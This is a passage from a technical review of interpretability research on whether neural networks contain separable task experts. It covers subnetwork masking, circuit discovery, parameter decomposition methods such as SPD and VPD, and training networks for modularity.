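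Their two arithmetic experiments differ in whether the two functions share inputs and outputs. In the first, a network either adds or multiplies a pair of two-digit numbers and keeps the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selects the operation. In the second, the network performs two additions, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own inputs and outputs. The researchers ran both experiments on a feed-forward network and on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Every network solved its full task almost perfectly before anything was removed.

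| Functions | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add, multiply | feed-forward | addition's | 13% | 69% |
| | | multiplication's | 17% | 20% |
| | LSTM | addition's | 2% | 6% |
| | | multiplication's | 2% | 1% |
| add, add | feed-forward | first addition's | 20% | 94% |
| | | second addition's | 21% | 92% |
| | LSTM | first addition's | 2% | 100% |
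| | | second addition's | 2% | 99% |

Addition and multiplication relied on many of the same weights, but the networks learned addition twice, with nearly independent weights for each instance. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends mostly on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs, and only a little on whether the functions are similar. They still see some specialisation in the first experiment, because addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the input and output. But multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself lowers the Jaccard index, and the removal test showed that the separation was limited.

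One proposed explanation for the lack of reuse is that routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network must bring each pair to the adder in the same format and send each result to the right place. An ordinary layer can move information only by multiplying it by weights, which usually also changes its format.

An experiment with images of handwritten digits supported the same conclusion. Each new task used a different fixed shuffle of the pixels, so a new first layer could in principle undo the shuffle and leave the rest of the network unchanged. But the networks shared under 20% of their weights with earlier tasks while free weights remained, and shared more only when a layer was full.

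The language experiments tested whether a network reuses the same weights for a word in different combinations. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network translates into "JUMP JUMP". The researchers trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, then learned masks from restricted sets, such as one in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from the restricted set, although the full networks had learned them. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". Masks learned from easy problems in algebra, calculus and arithmetic likewise lowered a transformer's accuracy on hard problems of the same type.

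Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had memorised patterns for particular combinations and had no general rule. That is plausible, but the size penalty is another possible explanation. A mask keeps whatever is enough for its training examples, so it may keep a shortcut and delete a general rule that the full network uses.

Image classification gave the strongest evidence for specialisation. The researchers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and learned a mask over its weights from nine of the classes. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while the other classes lost little. Without the weights needed only for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have a blue background.

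These results could be products of the masking itself, since earlier work had shown that a mask alone can make a network of random weights perform a task. Csordás and colleagues checked this by applying masks to about half of the layers. In all but one of the networks they tried, the masked and unmasked layers still worked together with little loss. They also edited a double-addition network so that its hidden layers could not tell the two pairs apart, and the method correctly detected almost complete sharing. Two masks trained separately for the same pair of image classes had a Jaccard overlap of 93%. However, *Double-Scoring* (2026) found that many different masks give comparable behaviour, so such stability is not universal.

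### What later work confirmed and changed

Specialisation also appears in larger networks. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained vision models to find the odd one out among four images when the other three obey a compound rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They learned a mask that isolates a subnetwork for one half of the rule, "inside". If the network computes the two halves separately, this subnetwork should do better on cases that depend on "inside", and the network without it should do better on cases that depend on "touching". Many models showed this pattern, though most did so imperfectly. In language models, pretraining made the pattern more consistent. The study did not test whether a network uses one "inside" detector in several places, so it has no bearing on the finding about reuse.

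In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that specialisation depends on how a network is trained. They trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once, with or without a penalty on weight size. To extract a subnetwork for each rule, they scored every weight by its effect on that rule and kept the top quarter in each layer. In the deepest hidden layer, a measure of how far important weights serve a single rule was 0.88 with a fairly strong penalty and 0.28 with none. The first layer stayed largely shared. Without the penalty, the extracted subnetworks only partly performed their own rules, but this may only mean that such a network needs more than a quarter of its weights for each rule.

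Shi and colleagues also connected extracted subnetworks along new pathways and, without retraining, reproduced a composite function that the network had learned. So a researcher can reuse the subnetworks. Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network reuses them by itself, and the evidence from language models is mixed.

The case study in *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning* seems at first to contradict them. The researchers asked CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". One of the two circuits mentioned earlier came from prompts with an instruction, and the other from prompts with three worked examples. Edge Pruning puts a gate on each connection and uses resample ablation, taking the replacement activations from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer.

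| Subnetwork | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The two circuits share 653 edges, which make up the 62.7% overlap reported earlier and give a Jaccard index of 0.35. Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. The shared edges also do much of the task by themselves, so the model uses some of the same machinery in both settings. However, both kinds of prompt contain the same expressions and require the same one-word answers, so the result fits the view that common inputs and outputs lead to sharing.

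A better test would keep the function and change the form of the input. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) comes close to this with models that accept both text and images. When Qwen2-7B-VL counted objects, the important components differed depending on whether the objects were listed in words or shown in a picture. This agrees with the 2020 finding, although counting objects in a picture also requires the model to recognise them.

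### Circuits for string edits and image categories

If subcircuits are functional building blocks, it should be possible to combine them. Mondorf and colleagues tried this with a transformer with 58 million weights, trained on ten string operations such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They learned one mask over neurons for each operation. The overlap between most pairs of circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift, which all reorder a string, overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

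The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for echo (repeat the last symbol), repeat (write the string twice) and swap could all copy strings fairly well, but the copy circuit could not do the other three tasks. This suggests that the network reuses its copying components, at least when all ten operations share the same inputs and outputs.

The researchers then combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every neuron that appears in either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo, but their union did it with 78% accuracy. The union of swap and reverse reached 33% accuracy on shift, which moves the first symbol to the end. But adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit cut its accuracy at reversing strings from 96% to 45%.

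Mondorf and colleagues take the unions as a sign of some modularity, but this evidence is weak because the full network could already do all of these tasks and a union restores more of that network. A better test would add as many random neurons to the repeat circuit as the union does, then check whether the circuit can perform echo.

Image categories give less reason to expect small experts. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 categories that AlexNet, an early image classifier, can recognise. They extended the method from *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022), which scores each connection by its activation times the gradient of the target unit. They then removed the lowest-scoring connections until accuracy fell below a threshold. On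 new images, the circuits kept 90.9% of the full network's accuracy on average (47.5% against 52.3%). But the average sparsity was only 45.3%, so a typical circuit still held roughly half of the network.

Most pairs of category circuits overlapped heavily, although some were quite distinct. Subcircuits this large would overlap even by chance, since two random halves of a network have a Jaccard index of about ⅓. The class-specific weights in the CIFAR-10 experiment are compatible with heavy overlap, because a category can depend on a few weights of its own while sharing most of its circuit with other categories.

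### Where fine-tuning puts a specialism

A related question is where a new skill goes when fine-tuning turns a general model into a specialist. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, ran the original model and the specialist on the same input and copied the activations of selected components from the specialist into the original. The share of the improvement that returns is

$$\text{recovery}(S) = \frac{\text{score}(\text{original with } S \text{ patched}) - \text{score}(\text{original})}{\text{score}(\text{specialist}) - \text{score}(\text{original})}$$

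where $S$ is the set of copied components. The rest of the original model keeps running, so $S$ is not a sufficient subcircuit for the task. It accounts for the difference between two models.

Asiaee fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small language model, separately on three sets of questions, then ranked its 384 attention heads and 24 feed-forward layers by how much each recovered alone. Asiaee measured recovery by the log probability the model gave to the reference answer.

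| Questions | Recovered by top 5 components | Recovered by top 16 | Share of improvement from the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| school mathematics (GSM8K) | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| general knowledge (MMLU) | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

Each reference answer ends with a stop marker, and on the two sets with short answers, most of the improvement came from predicting that marker. The last column therefore changes how the others should be interpreted. The specialists gained little expertise. The general-knowledge specialist scored 24% on four-way multiple choice, about the same as guessing, and the biomedical one answered "yes" to 99.7% of its questions. So the five components largely encode giving a short answer and stopping. On mathematics, where the marker mattered little, the improvement was spread much more widely across components.

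Patching scores also did not identify the best layers to train. Asiaee trained small sets of added weights on selected layers, keeping the number of trainable weights constant. On mathematics, layers chosen by patching score gave a higher error (1.31) than random layers (1.28) or all layers together (1.23). On the other two datasets, their advantage was within the variation between runs. The selection used only attention-head scores, even though feed-forward layers were among the most important components, so a different selection rule might work better.

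### Behaviour that the test set does not cover

Sufficiency concerns average performance, which can hide disagreements between a circuit and the full model, even on the test set. The CodeLlama circuit for prompts with an instruction was 2.75 points less accurate than the full model, but it gave a different answer on 10% of the expressions. It made new errors while avoiding some of the full model's.

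Small changes to the inputs can matter much more. Rai and colleagues made variants of four standard tasks by changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested 136 pairs of variants to see whether each circuit also worked on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B reads a list of objects in boxes and outputs the contents of a given box. The circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

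A sufficient subcircuit may not correspond to a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored below zero on the box questions, and the one found on box questions alone recovered only 12% on addition, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms. This could not be seen from the mixed circuit's scores alone, and the same could happen unnoticed in any dataset that a researcher treats as one task.

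Some recent methods test for more than sufficiency. *Query Circuits* (2025) also tests for necessity. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) learns masks for a single fact in a single task, such as completing a sentence or answering a multiple-choice question. Removing the selected parts must stop the model from producing that fact in that task, while preserving the same fact in other tasks and other facts in the same task. These conditions rule out more false candidates, but they too apply only to the inputs the researcher thought to include.

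A subcircuit can fail outside those inputs without any visible sign. Csordás and colleagues found addition subnetworks in a feed-forward network and an LSTM, and both scored 100% on a test set of additions. When given multiplication problems, the feed-forward network's subnetwork added the numbers despite the instruction to multiply, while the LSTM's tended to produce numbers that were neither the sum nor the product.

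## The view that the parts are components of the weights, not neurons

A subcircuit search needs a task before it can start, and it can only keep or ablate parts that the network's design supplies, such as neurons or connections. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions. It treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for vectors of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

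Each $P_c$ is a parameter component. The components are trained so that, on any one input, the network gives the same output with only a few of them. No task is specified in advance, and a component can span small parts of many neurons. An expert for a task would be the set of components the network needs for that task's inputs.

The earlier example of three features that share two neurons shows why this could work where a mask over neurons fails. The matrix that writes the features into the neurons has one column per feature, so it is the sum of three simpler matrices:

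$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & 0 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting the last matrix removes the third feature and leaves the second at full strength, although both neurons are still there.

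### Many small networks inside one larger network

This example only stores features. An expert also has to compute with them, usually over several layers, and the errors from sharing neurons can grow at each layer. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) described how to build one large network that runs many small ones. Its error calculation for several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected the construction.

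The corrected version has $T$ small networks with $d$ neurons per layer and a large network with $D$ neurons per layer. $D$ is smaller than $Td$, so the small networks cannot each have neurons of their own. Instead, the construction copies every small neuron onto $S$ large ones, and allows neurons from different small networks to have at most one large neuron in common. The weights of a layer in the large network are

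$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t$$

Here $U_t$ recovers the activations of small network $t$ by averaging over the copies, $w_t$ holds that network's weights, and $E_t$ copies the results onto neurons in the next layer. The sum has one term per expert, even though the experts share neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and holds six one-neuron networks, one for each pair of neurons. Each network's value is written to both neurons in its pair and read back as their average. If only the network on neurons 1 and 2 is active, with the value 1, both neurons hold 1 and their average is correct. The average is ½ for the four networks that use just one of those neurons, and 0 for the network on neurons 3 and 4. Setting averages below ¾ to 0 removes the false readings. But if the network on neurons 1 and 3 is also active with the value 1, neuron 1 holds 2 while neurons 2 and 3 each hold 1.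 The average for the network on neurons 2 and 3 is then 1, although that network should be off.

The construction therefore works only if few small networks are active at once. Their number, $z$, must be far below $D/d$, which is how many would fit side by side without sharing. Inactive networks must also ignore small errors, because otherwise the noise they pick up from active networks passes back into the active ones at the next layer. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active network is of the order

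$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}}$$

at layer $l$. Keeping even the worst errors below the signal limits the number of small networks to

$$T_{\max} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Since $D^2$ and $d^2$ are the numbers of weights in a large and a small layer, the small networks together cannot have more weights than the large one. Storage is far cheaper, because the number of features that a layer can hold without computing on them grows exponentially with $D$.

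In the 2024 version, which has a residual stream, most weights of the large network serve several small networks. The corrected version has no residual stream, and its limit on overlap means that a weight serves about one small network on average, so the small networks mainly share neurons.

The limit is also hard to approach. *Rotations in Superposition* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, whose weights were set by hand to run many small networks. Each small network has four neurons per layer and rotates a two-dimensional vector if a switch is on. Without sharing neurons, 250 of them would fit. The formula gives 62,500 with one active at a time, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, about 500 already caused problems within a few layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq speculate that a model like GPT-2 may not have many more independent circuits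 than neurons, and that it memorises so much by sharing lookups, such as one for all facts whose answer is "Paris".

So overlapping experts can exist as separate terms in a sum of weights, but the construction is weak evidence that training produces them, because it assumes that the circuits are unrelated and that a designer chooses the weights.

### Choosing components by description length

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method needs a reason to prefer one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest description of the data. They introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Suppose a description lists the components used on each input. If the whole network is one component, the list is short but its single entry is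 as complicated as the network. If every weight is a component, the entries are simple but the list is enormous. APD looks for a compromise with a low total cost

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if input $x$ uses component $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $P_{c,l}$ is the component's share of weight matrix $l$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The information bottleneck also rewards brevity, but it limits information about the input, whereas APD limits the machinery used to process it.

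APD's components must add up to the original weights, few of them should be needed per input, and each should be simple. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's influence on the output, keeps the $k$ most influential, and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. To keep the components simple, it penalises a smooth substitute for their rank. APD recovered the known mechanisms, up to a small error, in three toy models, including one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons.

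But APD was impractical for anything larger. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, listed three faults and repaired them in June 2025 with a method called SPD:

- Each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and leaves it until later to group them into components.
- APD needs to know $k$, the number of components in use, and a wrong value gives wrong components. SPD learns how many subcomponents each input needs.
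- Gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were gone. SPD ablates subcomponents by random amounts and learns which ablations are harmless.

SPD did better than APD on toy models. In a model that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents and used five, one per feature. These averaged 99% of the correct size, while APD shrank its components to about 90%. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then added a middle layer that passes the two dimensions through unchanged. SPD found the same five subcomponents and two more for the new layer, while APD failed.

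The two methods also gave different results for the model with 50 neurons. Both split its input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 parts, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that nearly always act together and so form one larger component. The SPD paper attributes APD's result to a badly chosen $k$. But SPD is also sensitive to one of its settings. When the penalty on the number of active subcomponents was too strong, SPD too split the output matrix into roughly one part per function.

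Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. Their toy model had to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it, and SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. They also decomposed GPT-2, using 96 subcomponents and only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two subcomponents made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

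### How VPD tests its components

Random ablation can miss the combination that breaks a network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a deliberate search for such combinations and called the resulting method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They also added a penalty to stop unrelated computations from merging into one subcomponent.

VPD writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

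$$W^l = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l$$

The product $u v^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $v$ and outputs $u$ scaled by the result. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The leftover $\Delta^l$ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents don't cover, so the full sum is always exact.

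Each subcomponent gets a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that the network needs it there, and 0 means that any amount of ablation should be harmless. A separate transformer predicts these values from the network's activations. VPD then draws a mask for each subcomponent,

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and multiplies the subcomponent by $m$. If $g$ is 0.3, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1. The leftover always has importance 0, so the network has to work without it. Since VPD ablates weights, it doesn't need to choose a replacement activation as the methods in the previous section do.

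VPD chooses $r$ in two ways. Random ablation draws each $r$ uniformly. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the combination of values that changes the network's output most. In both cases, training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance values to keep the output close to the original.

To see why every permitted combination has to work, suppose the output is $y = 5x_1 - 5x_2 + 2x_3$, and components A, B and C supply one term each. On the input (1, 1, 1), A and B cancel:

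| Mask for A | Mask for B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 |
| ½ | 1 | −½ |

If the only test were removing A and B together, both would look unimportant, even though the network computes both terms and A visibly affects the output when $x_2$ is 0. When both have importance 0, VPD can vary their masks separately, and the squared error is $25(m_A - m_B)^2$. Random masks give an average error of about 4.2, and adversarially chosen masks give the maximum of 25. Raising only A's importance doesn't help, because adversarial masks can still remove B. Training must either mark both as important or merge them into one component that computes $5(x_1 - x_2)$, which is inactive on this input.

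The same requirement rules out a trivial solution, a lookup table with one component for each training example. Each component would reproduce the right output for its example and have importance 1 on that example and 0 on all others. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would have no connection to the network's mechanisms. This solution fails once the components for other examples can be partly switched on.

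An expert for a task would also need this robustness. If a set of components $S_1$ is enough for one input and $S_2$ is enough for another, their union should be enough for both, because the extra components are harmless. Subcircuits found with ordinary masks don't guarantee this, as Mondorf and colleagues showed when they combined string-edit circuits.

Two penalties keep the description short. The size penalty adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, for some positive power $p$, and so rewards using few of them at each position. It does not always separate unrelated mechanisms. If two subcomponents write in the same direction $u$, then

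$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u (v_1 + v_2)^\top$$

so their sum is also rank-one and can replace both. Suppose each is needed at eight positions and never at the same one. The size penalty is 16 whether they are merged or separate. The frequency penalty multiplies each $g^p$ by

$$\log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{positions}} g^p\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the batch of text. The merged subcomponent costs $16 \log_2 17 \approx 65$, and the separate ones cost $2 \times 8 \log_2 9 \approx 51$, so training prefers to keep them apart.

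The full loss has five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{size}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

The first two measure how much the output changes under each kind of ablation, and the last is the average squared size of the leftover weights. The constants $\beta_1$ to $\beta_5$ set how much each term counts.

### What VPD found in a small language model

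Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights, and left out the token embeddings. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 at each position, or 2.1% of those alive.

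The loss measures how well each selection reproduces the original model. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that it had used when it first reached the same loss.

| What runs, without the leftover | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant subcomponents randomly ablated | 2.84 | 27% |
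| only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

By this measure, the seemingly small rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 undoes most of the model's training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier replacement of a single layer of GPT-4 that recovered 10%.

Adversarial ablation exposed a larger weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and the ablated model, which is zero when their predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. So ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is the wrong aim, because an adversary can add up small amounts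 of noise from many idle parts in ways that would not occur in practice. That is reasonable, but they do not know how much robustness is enough, and they expect a better method could achieve substantially more. Until one does, the union of many sets of components might not behave as intended.

Individual subcomponents often have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be", and together they help detect phrases such as "it is". Most subcomponents of the attention matrices span several heads, which supports the view that a head is not always the right unit of analysis.

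The size of a circuit depended heavily on the test. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind the model's prediction of a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Using the importance values as masks gave a circuit with 14 subcomponents, which predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial ablation. A search with adversarial ablation kept 162 subcomponents for the same prediction one step earlier, after "u".

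### Comparison with transcoders, and an edit by hand

Transcoders are the main alternative for breaking feed-forward layers into interpretable parts. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to imitate a feed-forward layer while activating few of its units. It replaces the original weights, whereas VPD divides them. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. But they had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output. When they matched the training objectives, this advantage disappeared, though VPD held up better when the evaluation differed from the training.

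VPD was better than transcoders at avoiding feature splitting, where a larger set of units breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the units they were given. In the interpretability test, a language model had to spot the odd one out among text examples that activate a part. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders when examples with importance below 0.1 were left out.

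Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. They picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction $u$ so that the model would predict "o", the mouth of a surprised face. This worked without much effect on other text. As a baseline, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank changes to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on every measure. One trained on ten examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the task because it suited the method, so the result shows that editing a component can change the model's behavior as intended, but it is little evidence of how often this will work.

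### A variant built on gradients

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025, also looks for a set of directions in weight space such that only a few matter on any one input. Christensen and Smith describe L3D as reconstructing gradients instead of weights. For each input, it takes the gradient of a measure of difference between outputs, which shows how small changes to the weights would alter the network's behaviour on that input. It then learns a set of directions such that the top $k$ are enough to reconstruct each gradient. The directions can have a rank above one, and L3D stores them compactly with a Tucker decomposition, which represents a large array as a small core array and one matrix per dimension.

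This avoids the search over ablations, but a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and removing an expert is a large change. For example, if an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in its scores has hardly any effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Ablating the weights behind those scores could still redirect the head's attention completely. L3D also does not require its directions to add up to the original weights, so they do not divide the network as VPD's components do. It again needs a value for $k$, which is one of the problems SPD was meant to fix.

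### Is the decomposition the right one, and can it scale?

The largest language model with a full published decomposition is still the four-layer one, which is tiny by current standards. Part of the reason is the amount of compute the method needs. Going by its stated dimensions, the transformer that predicts the importance values has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it analyses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* names better importance predictors and better adversarial search as conditions for progress.

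The choice of penalties is harder to defend than the amount of compute. VPD minimises the length of the description of the weights each input uses, while the aim is a short description of the computation. These can differ because a simple matrix may feed into a complicated interaction between neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank limit and the frequency penalty proxies, and say they have no reason to think these are optimal. Other penalties could give different components, and even with the same penalties, the result varies with the random starting point. The best matches between two decompositions of the four-layer model had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions.

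In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone leave too many possible decompositions. Their method, ASPD, ties each component to a feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix being decomposed rather than the model's final output. They compared it with VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models. In a matrix from the 2-billion-weight Gemma-2, VPD's components scored 0.20 on the odd-one-out test, the same as guessing, while ASPD's scored 0.62. VPD's components also fired on many of the same tokens as each other, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD's.

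This is evidence that VPD does not scale well in its current form, although it comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only single matrices. But ASPD does not solve the original problem. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that components add up to the original weights and survive ablation in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their results. Without those requirements, we have less reason to expect the union of several components to work as an expert.

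Researchers also have less need to abandon neurons than the early papers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers adopted these networks, which rewrite activations as a few active features, largely because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. VPD's results suggest something similar. The four-layer model that VPD decomposed has 12,288 feed-forward neurons and fewer than 10,000 live subcomponents, even counting those in the attention layers. The model therefore shows no sign of the vast number of independent circuits that superposition allows in theory, unless VPD missed or merged many of them.

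### From thousands of pieces to a task expert

A subcomponent that responds to the word "it" is not an expert in any ordinary sense, so subcomponents have to be grouped. VPD includes a clustering method that is again based on description length. It starts with single subcomponents and merges groups step by step, stopping when the total description is shortest. Suppose two subcomponents are each active at 100 positions. If the positions are the same, merging the subcomponents cuts the list of active parts from 200 entries to 100. If the positions are all different, the list still has 200 entries, and each entry now refers to something twice as complicated. A constant sets the balance between the number of groups and their complexity.

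One resulting component handles left angle brackets and has subcomponents in two attention layers. But the clustering considers only whether subcomponents are active at the same position, so it can miss a mechanism that reads one token and acts at a later one. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the constant carefully and rarely used the clusters. Even a perfect clustering would group parts that act together, and such a group may not correspond to a task that anyone cares about.

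The closest thing to a task expert comes from choosing the inputs in advance, which gives up part of the original idea. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses. The method trains on these target inputs and on general text in parallel. On target inputs, an adversary can ablate the leftover term, so the subcomponents must perform the computation without it. On general text, the leftover term stays fully on and absorbs every mechanism that the target inputs do not need.

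The general text was essential. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested a 12-layer model that completes the standard Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they decomposed it on these two prompts alone, much as Christensen and Smith had done with their two sentences, ablating any of the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text. When they included general text in the decomposition, they could erase either completion with almost no side effects. They also made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np" by swapping the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents.

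For a broader task, they returned to the four-layer model and targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these subcomponents matched the original fairly well on CSS (KL divergence of about 0.6) and much less well on every other language tested (2 or more). Whether they count as a sufficient subcircuit depends on how much divergence is acceptable. The method may miss backup mechanisms, since one of several redundant mechanisms can be enough to reproduce the output.

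The CSS submodel is an expert that can run alone, but it is not a separate part of the network, because many of its 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore could not remove only the model's CSS ability by ablating all of them, and had to look for subcomponents that often fire on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such subcomponents individually made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged.

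## The view that separable experts must be created by training

Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss. Two networks can have the same loss even if one has its skills in separate neurons and the other has them mixed together, so ordinary training does not reward separation. On this view, a researcher who wants separable experts has to reward separation or impose it, either during pretraining or by retraining a finished network.

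### A skill that networks could not learn alone

The most direct way to create an expert is to train a network on one task and nothing else. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task on which this fails. The input is a string of bits, made up of a few control bits followed by many task bits. Each control bit stands for its own set of task bits, and the sets don't overlap. The network has to say whether the sets that are switched on contain an odd or an even number of ones. Here is a small version with three control bits, each standing for three task bits:

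| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 101 100 010 | 101 | even |
| 0 1 0 | 101 100 010 | 100 | odd |
| 1 1 0 | 101 100 010 | 101 100 | odd |

The first two rows are simple tasks and the third is a composite. A network that can do the simple tasks has a shortcut to the composite, because an even number plus an odd number is odd.

The main experiment used 64 task bits, and each of four control bits stood for four of them. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers. When the training data contained the four simple tasks and the composite of all four, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it, although they saw five times as many composite examples.

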